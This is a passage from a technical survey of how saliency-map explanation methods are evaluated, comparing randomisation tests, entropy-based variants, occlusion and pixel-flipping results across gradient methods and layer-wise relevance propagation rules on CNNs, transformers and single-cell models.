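Binder and colleagues expect gradient × input to inherit the noise, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to inherit less of it. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the photograph and averages their maps. If averaging N maps divides the variance of the gradient noise by N, the earlier formula becomes r / (1 + q/N). With r = 0.6 and q = 4, the correlation is 0.12 for a single map and about 0.56 for an average over 50 copies. The averaged map is clearer, but someone choosing N to do well in the test would choose 1, which switches the smoothing off. The published version of Binder and colleagues' paper warns that tuning a method's settings on the test may select noisier explanations.

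### Averaging the noise away

If gradient methods get good results because of noise, removing the noise should make their results worse without affecting other methods. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests this with a variant of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) called Smooth MPRT. For each photograph, the researcher makes 50 slightly perturbed copies, averages the trained network's maps over them, does the same for the randomized network, and compares the two averages. The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and randomized the layers from the input upwards.

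The direction of the result fits the noise explanation. SSIM rose strongly for gradient methods, including SmoothGrad, which already does some averaging. It barely changed for guided backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, which modify the backward pass. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18.

About nine tenths of the largest gap therefore remained in both networks. If noise were the main cause of the gap, averaging should have closed most of it. More copies would probably not have changed this, since the results levelled off at around 50 copies and were much the same at 300. The theory also implies that noise should be a bigger problem in VGG-16 than in ResNet-18, because VGG-16 has no skip connections, but the gap narrowed by about 0.04 in both.

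The experiment may understate the effect of noise, though. The largest gap depends only on the two most extreme methods, so a gradient method's score could change a lot without affecting it. Randomizing from the input upwards had also already narrowed the differences between methods. The experiment may instead overstate the effect, because averaging blurs real detail along with noise, and blurring alone may make two maps look more alike. On this evidence, noise helps gradient methods in the test, but most of the gap between the best and worst methods has another source, possibly real differences in how strongly the methods respond to the weights.

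Averaging also doesn't remove the seeded noise. The maps for all 50 copies come from the same network weights and therefore the same seed, so their average is the original noise map. If the seed also included the photograph, the average would be a fainter noise map, which the usual rescaling would restore to full strength. Averaging raises a method's similarity score only if its maps contain something besides noise. The paper also cautions that noisiness is arguably part of a method. A user who gets noisy maps in practice learns little from a result for averaged maps.

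### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The same paper offers a second variant, Efficient MPRT, which drops the similarity score. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and highest when they spread evenly over all of them. The result for a method is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

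[ξ(map after) − ξ(map before)] / ξ(map before).

The idea is that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map should be too. This variant catches the seeded noise. If the noise is spread evenly, its entropy is at the maximum both before and after randomization, so it does not rise. In the experiments, a control method that returned random maps always scored lower than it did in the original test, but LRP-ε (a version of LRP that keeps negative contributions), Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below it.

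Across ten methods and four combinations of network and dataset, no method consistently ranked first. The rankings differed considerably from those of the original test, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The paper treats the entropy of pure noise as the score for perfect faithfulness, and no method reached it. But a correct map of a random network needn't look like noise. When 80% of an MNIST image is black, a correct map of the pixels' contributions puts 80% of its scores in one histogram bin, and its entropy can't exceed about 31% of the maximum.

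A histogram also does not record where the scores were. Shuffling the pixels of every map would leave the entropy, and therefore the result, unchanged. So although the variant exposes one kind of uninformative map, it misses maps whose scores are in the wrong places.

The paper compares the reliability of the three versions of the test, whose results should hold steady under small disturbances and change under large ones. One of the two new versions beat the original in all 16 settings, though often by less than a standard deviation, and the highest score was 0.74 out of 1. Because these scores measure only the stability of a test's results, they can't show that the test measures the right thing.

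### A yes-or-no check or a ranking

Binder and colleagues would keep the similarity score as a binary test of whether randomizing a model's parameters has any effect on the explanation. They reject using the score to decide which of two methods is better, partly because occlusion tests ranked methods in a conflicting order.

Such a check needs a definition of "any effect". For a method without random steps, two runs on the same network give identical maps, so any difference after randomization comes from the weights. For SmoothGrad, which draws random numbers, the researcher would have to run it twice on the same network and see whether randomizing the weights changes the map more than rerunning the method does. A method that produced fresh noise on every run would fail this check, while the seeded noise would correctly pass because it depends on the weights.

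As a yes-or-no check, the test is easy to pass. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the explanations from every method tested changed at least slightly, and the paper concludes that all the methods pass, including guided backpropagation. An edge detector with a thousandth of the gradient added would also pass. Used this way, the test only catches methods that ignore the weights entirely. This will disappoint researchers who want to choose among methods, and they understandably go back to comparing the scores.

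*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), an example from climate science, evaluates explanation methods for networks that identify the decade of a global temperature map. Users choose the properties that matter for their task, such as robustness, faithfulness or sensitivity to the weights, then pick a method by its scores or ranks on those properties. To measure sensitivity to the weights, the paper disturbs each layer in turn and averages the rank correlations between the original explanation and the new ones.

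The gradient and its smoothed variants did best on this measure, ahead of gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP. The order was largely reversed for faithfulness, which the paper measured by masking parts of the temperature map and recording the change in the prediction. The paper chose LRP-z, which keeps both positive and negative contributions, to explain one of its networks. It also recommended adding a gradient-based SmoothGrad map because SmoothGrad did so well on randomization.

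Multiplication by the input, rather than noise, could explain this reversal. LRP-z is equivalent to gradient × input in this setting. Multiplying by the input helps a method predict the effect of masking, but it also puts the temperature map into the explanations of both the original and the disturbed network, which makes them more alike. The same design choice can therefore improve a method's faithfulness and worsen its randomization score. The paper attributes the faithfulness result to this multiplication, because the faithfulness measure requires contributions, which the plain gradient doesn't supply. The gradient's lower faithfulness scores therefore don't show that it is a bad measure of how the output would respond to a small change.

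### Fixed models and changed models

A wrong explanation can do as well on the randomization test as a correct one, even without noise and wherever the researcher sets the threshold. Suppose someone takes a perfectly faithful method and turns each finished map upside down. If the bird is at the top of the photograph, the high scores now fall on the ground below it. Both maps in every comparison have been turned the same way, so SSIM, rank correlation and squared error are unchanged. The randomization test therefore doesn't detect the error, but covering the highest-scored regions and watching the class score would quickly reveal it.

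A method can pass the test even if its maps are unfaithful, because the test compares the method's maps for two different networks and never compares a map with the network it is supposed to explain. A single map therefore has no randomization score, although faithfulness is a relation between one map and one network.

Binder and colleagues make a related practical objection, that the test seems "unrelated to any use-case in the deployment of a fixed well-trained model". A network with random upper layers is an implausible model given the training data, and they can't see what aspect of a well-trained model the test is meant to measure. They admit that occlusion has a similar fault, since a partly covered photograph is an implausible input and the result depends on what covers it. But occlusion doesn't change the trained model.

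This objection is sound for someone using a finished model, but weaker for someone building one. Fine-tuning often begins with a new, random output layer on top of trained ones, and a programming mistake can leave some layers without their learned weights. A developer who uses maps to find such faults needs them to differ between a trained and a partly random network, and debugging was the main purpose Adebayo and colleagues had in mind. Passing the test means that the maps will differ, but they may still not help the developer locate the fault.

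*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* similarly excludes the randomization test from its common notation, which covers eight existing criteria. Each criterion has a set of changed inputs to compare with the original, a rule for judging how the model's score responds, and a way of combining the judgements. The rule may use the model only through its scores for the original and changed inputs. The randomization test uses no model scores, and it changes the model's weights rather than the input. The paper argues that tests of this kind require additional structure, but not that they are invalid.

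Holding the model fixed doesn't produce a single ranking of explanations either. The paper proves that some of the criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and it argues that the criteria differ because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims. In its example, a bank must give an applicant two reasons for refusing a loan. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values credit each of the first two factors with 2, so the bank names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. Which pair of reasons is faithful depends on whether the notice is meant to divide up responsibility or to show the applicant what to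 fix.

Fixed-model tests can also miss explanations that don't depend on the model, which the randomization test was designed to detect. An edge detector could do fairly well under occlusion, because covering the outlines in a photograph is likely to hurt almost any classifier. But its output would be identical for every network, which a yes-or-no randomization check would reveal.

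## The disputed verdicts on layer-wise relevance propagation

The results of randomization and occlusion tests conflict most sharply for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Several versions of LRP produce almost the same map after much of the network has been randomized. Yet covering the regions that LRP scores highest often lowers the class score faster than covering the regions that gradient methods pick out. Part of the difficulty is that LRP is a family of rules that behave very differently, so a finding that LRP fails applies only to a particular rule, and usually only to a particular network.

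### The rules

A neuron's relevance is the amount of the output score that reaches it in the backward pass. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ its weight to neuron j in the next layer, and zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ its contribution to j. The rules differ in how they turn these contributions into shares of j's relevance, Rⱼ.

LRP-z, also known as LRP-0, makes the shares proportional to the contributions:

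Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,

where the sum over k includes the bias. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, this is gradient × input under another name. Suppose Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of the class score with respect to aⱼ. For an active neuron, the denominator equals aⱼ and cancels it. That leaves aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ over the active neurons, which is again an activation times its gradient, and the pattern repeats down to the pixels. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator so that the shares don't become enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

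The αβ rule treats the two signs separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

Here z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁻ is the size of the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contributions drop out. This version goes by the names α1β0 and z⁺. The γ rule also favours positive contributions but keeps the negative ones:

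Rᵢ = Σⱼ ((zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺)) · Rⱼ.

LRP-γ is the same as LRP-z at γ = 0 and approaches α1β0 as γ grows. The table shows the result of each rule for one neuron with relevance 3, whose inputs contribute 3, 1 and −1.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 2.57 | 0.86 | −0.43 |
| α1β0 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| α2β1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
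| α5β4 | 11.25 | 3.75 | −12 |

Every row adds up to 3, but α1β0 gives the third input a score of zero, while α5β4 gives it the largest score in magnitude. Users often combine rules in a composite, typically with LRP-z in the dense layers near the output and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers.

### Later layers that only rescale the map

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) made the main case against LRP in *When Explanations Lie*. They tested LRP, guided backpropagation and other methods that modify the backward pass on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a small CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional and two dense layers. They used 200 validation images.

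Their test randomized layers from the output down and measured the similarity of the maps with SSIM. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole α1β0 map without changing its pattern, so they compared the original with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher score. Maps from plain gradients, LRP-z and a few other methods changed, while those from α1β0 and most other modified methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after they had randomized some convolutional layers. The methods split the same way on ResNet-50.

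Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the code behind the 2018 results. It kept guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical once the randomization reached the early layers, which casts doubt on the 2018 figures that show these maps unchanged at every stage. This doubt is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation does depend on the convolutional layers. In the corrected runs, guided backpropagation still did not depend on the later layers.

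The explanation for α1β0 lies in the matrices it uses. Each backward step multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix of non-negative shares. Suppose a layer sends 60% of its first neuron's relevance to input 1 and 40% to input 2, and splits its second neuron's relevance 30% to 70%. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the step turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.4). If it all starts at the second, (0, 1) becomes (0.3, 0.7). After four such layers, the results are (0.433, 0.567) and (0.425, 0.575). The two maps are almost the same because each layer averages the relevances and keeps only 30% of the difference between the two lists.

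If every starting point leads to the same map up to a scaling factor, the product of the matrices has rank 1. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1 as it gets longer, provided the matrices converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The theorem concerns infinitely long products, so it doesn't show how close a 16-layer network comes to rank 1. In their simulation with random matrices matching VGG-16's layer sizes, the product was indistinguishable from rank 1 after seven steps. Convolutions slow the approach to rank 1, because each position exchanges relevance only with its neighbours.

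Negative shares can prevent the convergence. If the two neurons split their relevance as (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the difference between the two starting points doubles at every layer. LRP-z has negative shares, and its maps don't converge.

Top-down randomization doesn't change the activations below the randomized layers, so the α1β0 matrices for those layers don't change either. Only the relevances passed down from above change. When the product of the lower matrices is close to rank 1, those relevances can do little more than rescale the map or flip its sign, and researchers normalize the scale away before comparing maps. The remaining pattern depends on the image and the early layers, so the map still looks like a sensible picture of the object.

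A rank-1 product imposes a much stronger constraint than the one Binder and colleagues derive from trained lower layers, which concerns pixels those layers ignore. It also fixes the relative scores of all the pixels the lower layers respond to, which a faithful explanation does not require.

### Tests that leave the weights alone

Two further experiments in *When Explanations Lie* involve no random weights. In the random-logit test, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. For the methods that converge, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1. For the rest, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. In their example, they computed α1β0 maps of the same image on VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference (its total size) was 0.000371.

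Most objections to top-down randomization do not apply here. The network is the trained one, so it is not implausible and the objection that its function has hardly changed does not arise. The two class scores are different functions of the image, and a user who asks about each expects different answers. The two caveats about Nie and colleagues' comparison of classes still apply: ignored pixels leave some areas blank in both maps, and gradient noise may exaggerate the gap between the groups. Neither caveat explains why the two maps from α1β0 are almost identical everywhere.

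The cosine test measures the convergence directly. For each image, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevances at a late layer with five random vectors in turn, passed each one down through the network, and computed the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. The cosine should stay low if the starting relevances matter and reach 1 if the product has rank 1.

| Rule | Result of the cosine test |
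|---|---|
| LRP-z | No convergence |
| α1β0 | At least 0.99; median above 0.999999 on the small network |
| α2β1 | At least 0.99 |
| α5β4 | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| Composite | None in VGG-16's dense layers, then convergence in the convolutional ones |

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length, while at a cosine of 0.999999 they differ by about 0.14%. The evidence is therefore much stronger against α1β0 than against α2β1. In convolutional layers, the test also compares relevances at only one position at a time. A high cosine there shows that the pattern across channels is fixed at each position, but the balance between positions may still vary. The random-logit test does not have this limitation because it compares finished maps.

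A method called DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that negative shares are what matters. It compares each activation with its value for a reference image and tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but lets each affect the other. DeepLIFT did not converge until Sixt and colleagues removed this link between positive and negative relevance, as their theory predicts. Raising α and β also weakens the convergence, but the α5β4 maps were noisier, which the scores of 11.25 and −12 in the example above help explain.

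Composites are the hardest case to judge. On VGG-16, the composite's maps did change under randomization. Because the dense layers used LRP-z, the later weights determined how much relevance each region of the image received, but the αβ rule produced the same details within each region as before. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) explain that when the final convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid of positions, the composite can brighten or darken each cell of that grid but can't change the pattern inside it. They add that the researchers who introduced this composite found its maps sensitive to the class. A coarse grid may be enough to show which of two animals the network used, but not whether it used the ears or the whiskers.

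The composite did not avoid the problem on ResNet-50. The only dense layer follows an averaging step that gives every position the same relevance vector, so LRP-z cannot favour one region over another. The later convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) judged a composite more harshly. They randomized VGG-16 from the top and reported that the LRP-SPAF preset, guided backpropagation and Deep Taylor decomposition were invariant to the higher layers' weights, both by eye and by similarity score. They also tested LRP-ε but did not list it among the invariant methods. The objections to randomization tests apply here too, and the disagreement over composites on VGG-16 may be about how much local brightening counts as change.

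### Occlusion reverses the order

Binder and colleagues began their criticism of the test with the opposite result. They compared methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. Under top-down randomization, the maps from guided backpropagation and LRP changed less than those from the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Under occlusion, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed those three gradient-based methods.

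Five of the paper's six authors (Binder, Montavon, Müller, Samek and Lapuschkin, who earlier published under the name Bach) had co-written the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. They therefore had an interest in the outcome, but others can repeat the experiment.

For the occlusion test, they made a blurred copy of each image. They took the 30 square regions with the highest average scores and replaced them one at a time with the same regions from the blurred copy, recording how far the predicted probability fell. The squares were 8 or 15 pixels wide. Thirty squares cover less than 4% of a 224 × 224 image at the smaller size and at most 13% at the larger.

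Which LRP rules did well matters as much as the ranking. One of the variants sets β separately for each neuron. If P is the sum of the neuron's positive contributions and N the combined size of its negative ones, the rule requires

β / (1 + β) = N / P, which gives β = N / (P − N),

and caps β at 3. Since α is 1 + β, a positive contribution p gets the share (1 + β) · p/P = p / (P − N). That is exactly the share it gets under LRP-z. The rule therefore departs from LRP-z only where the cap applies, in neurons whose negative contributions amount to more than three quarters of the positive ones. With P = 10 and N = 9, LRP-z would pass on 10 times the neuron's relevance as positive scores and 9 times as negative scores. The capped rule passes on 4 and 3 times. (The supplement's own solution for β has P + N in the denominator. That would keep β below one half, close to α1β0, and leave the cap with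 nothing to do, so it is probably a misprint.)

On this reading, the variant is a restrained form of gradient × input, with many negative shares, and the rank-1 theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply to the composite in Binder and colleagues' VGG-16 experiment, which used LRP-0 in the dense layers and the γ rule in the convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01. Their ResNet-34 experiment on skip connections used LRP-ε in the dense layer and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP-z, three settings of the αβ rule and composites of the two, but no γ rule. The two papers overlap less than their conclusions suggest, and a good occlusion score for one rule can't show that another rule's explanations depend on the class.

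Binder and colleagues cite *When Explanations Lie* as a paper that recommends discarding methods based on the randomization test. Their main text doesn't discuss the paper's rank-1 theorem, random-logit test or cosine test. Their objections therefore answer only the part of its case that relies on random weights.

### What occlusion can miss

The choice of blurred patches may favour maps that follow edges, though this is an inference from the procedure and not a finding of the paper. Binder and colleagues chose blurring because it removes texture but preserves an image's colours, which makes the altered image less implausible than one with random patches. But blurring hardly changes a smooth patch of blue. If a network recognized a scene by its blue sky, blurring the sky would not affect its output, and a map that correctly highlighted the sky would look unfaithful. Blurring would always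 alter the patches ranked highest by a map that emphasized outlines and fur, as maps from guided backpropagation and several LRP rules do. Running an edge detector through the same test would show how large this advantage is.

A second inference is that a map can do well even if it ignores the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and covering it lowers the score for the right label whether the map highlighted the object as evidence for that label or only because it stood out. Sixt and colleagues make a closely related point. They say so few people had noticed the problem because MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet contain only one class of object per image, so people can't tell from a map that it ignores the class.

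The good result for guided backpropagation supports this suspicion. Nie and colleagues had already found that its maps are almost the same for different classes, yet guided backpropagation beat the gradient methods in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test. Either class-insensitivity barely lowers a method's score on that test, or other merits outweigh it, so a good score can't show that a method distinguishes between classes.

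Images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, would settle the question more directly. A researcher could cover the regions that a method scores highest for "cat" and check that the model's cat score falls more than its dog score, then repeat the test for "dog". If the method returned the same map for both, the researcher would cover the same regions each time, and the method would fail at least one half of the test.

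An experiment on questions about pictures comes close to this design. CLEVR is a set of computer-generated scenes of several simple objects, with questions such as what shape or colour a particular object is. In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek reported that α1β0 maps picked out the objects relevant to each question particularly well, and suggested that the convergence might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of questions correctly, then compared 1,000 α1β0 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same kind.

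The map for the wrong answer looked the same as the map for the right one, but changing the question moved the highlights to other objects. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this difference to the architecture. The network combines a summary of the question with the image features from every pair of positions in an 8 × 8 grid, before its last layers produce an answer. The question can therefore change the activations that determine the lower matrices, while the choice of answer changes only the relevance at the top of the network.

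Both papers measured real properties of the maps, which highlighted the right object but did not depend on the network's answer. The maps would pass a test that checks only whether the highlights fall on the right object, even though, as Sixt and Landgraf point out, the map would be the same if the network were altered to answer "sphere" instead of "cube".

How much this matters depends on the use. Sixt and colleagues allow that it may do little harm in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features predict the disease and there is no second object in the image. It is more serious for a developer who has retrained only the last layers for a new task. Even then, people may detect a faulty last layer from the labels rather than the maps. In a study with 54 participants by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, people rejected a classifier whose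 top layer had been reset because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. However, the study showed participants only gradient-based maps.

Tests that remove parts of the input also disagree among themselves. Sixt and colleagues cite a version that removes the highest-scored pixels from the images and retrains the network on what is left, so that strange-looking inputs can't cause a fall in accuracy. In that test, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly, and both did worse than a random choice of pixels. So when occlusion and randomization conflict, occlusion can't be treated as the settled measure of faithfulness. In the published version of their paper, Binder and colleagues warn against relying on any single method of evaluation, and that warning applies to occlusion too.

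### Deep Taylor decomposition as a justification

Defenders of α1β0 could also appeal to theory. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives relevance scores by comparing the image x with a root point x̃, a similar input for which the class score is zero. In its example, x̃ is the same photograph with the building blurred out. To first order, the class score of x is then the sum over pixels of the gradient at x̃ times xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, and each term is that pixel's relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition applies this expansion to one layer at a time instead of to the whole network.

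For a single neuron with weights w and relevance R, a root point lies somewhere along a line from the neuron's input in a direction v. The resulting score is

Rᵢ = (wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ) · R.

If v is the input itself and the bias is zero, the resulting rule is LRP-z. If v keeps only the inputs with positive weights, the rule is α1β0. The theory therefore yields these rules only after someone has chosen the direction v, and Sixt and Landgraf argue that it offers no principled way to choose.

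Sixt and Landgraf proved two results about the choice of root points in ReLU networks. If the root points stay constant for small changes in a layer's input, the method reduces to a gradient times the difference between input and root point, much like gradient × input. If the root points vary with the input, the scores also depend on how quickly they change, and a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation. The theory also requires each root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, where the network's gradient is constant. Sixt and Landgraf tested this requirement with 1,000 random inputs on a small, untrained three-layer network. For the γ rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, and nearly 14% left the network's output unchanged, although a root point is supposed to remove the evidence for that output.

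Sixt and Landgraf used one small random network only to show that the rules don't guarantee valid root points, and one counterexample is enough for that. The result removes a reason to trust the α1β0 rule despite the random-logit results, but it doesn't prove that α1β0 maps are wrong, since a rule can work without a good derivation. It also leaves researchers to choose between LRP rules by experiment, and the choice then depends on which test they prefer.

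### Later tests, including transformers

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found the same insensitivity in SplitLRP, a relative of LRP that splits a network into two streams with non-negative weights and propagates relevance through them. Randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 left the rank correlation with the original maps at about 1.00. The paper also attributes this to the non-negative matrices, but for a different reason. In its account, values in the split streams grow so large that changes in the final layers have little effect. Versions that split the network at a later layer were more sensitive. The paper acknowledges Binder and colleagues' objections and uses the test only as a supplementary diagnostic.

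Transformers make it harder to say what counts as LRP. Their attention layers mix information from different parts of the input in proportions that depend on the input, and their normalization layers divide by statistics of the activations. Under the ordinary rules, relevance no longer adds up to the output. Some versions of LRP solve this problem by treating the proportions and statistics as constants. Another version, AttnLRP, also sends relevance through the calculation that produces the proportions.

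*Playing the network backward* compares several of these versions on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Under full randomization, as the paper defines it, the sizes of α2β1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.454 with those in its original maps, the highest of any method. The weights that steer attention kept their trained values, which may account for part of this. The table gives results from the paper's pixel-flipping test, which replaces the highest-scored pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the model's output, and from a related measure called selectivity. Lower is better for both, and the figures are averages over 565 test images.

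| Method | Pixel flipping, first 20% | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 6.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 5.03 |
| α2β1 | 6.97 | 4.85 |
| γ rule | 6.64 | 4.45 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 4.58 |

The conflict that Binder and colleagues found on convolutional networks therefore recurs on a transformer. On pixel flipping, the method whose maps changed least under randomization was clearly better than the plain gradient and about as good as SmoothGrad. The paper comes partly from the Fraunhofer institute where several of Binder's co-authors are based, so it is not a fully independent replication.

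The same paper also ran its comparison on Pascal VOC, whose photographs often show objects of several classes, and generated maps for one class at a time. LRP rules again did best on faithfulness, so their success can't be due only to images having one main object. But the leading rules in its tests were AttnLRP, the γ rule and LRP-ε, which all allow negative shares, so the result doesn't vindicate α1β0.

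The paper also diagnoses the randomization failure in more detail. It treats the backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the output to the input and measures how much the weighting of these paths shifts when the network's weights are randomized. The shift was large from the first randomized layer on, even for images whose maps stayed similar. The calculation behind an αβ map therefore does depend on the later weights, but this dependence disappears when the method sums all the paths that end at the same pixel. The paper states that this does not excuse the maps, since users see only the sums.

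*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied LRP to three models that process gene activity in individual cells. Two are language models adapted to the task, and the third, scGPT, was built for it. The test masked genes in order of relevance, and LRP was the most faithful method on all three models. A list of genes has no visual edges, so a preference for edges can't explain the result.

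The comparison does favour LRP in another way, because the researchers used the same faithfulness evaluation to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model. The best of several variants tends to score well partly by luck. If ten variants were equally faithful and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would be expected to lie about one and a half standard deviations above their average. The gene rankings came from separate sets of cells, which guards against fitting to particular cells but not against this selection of rules.
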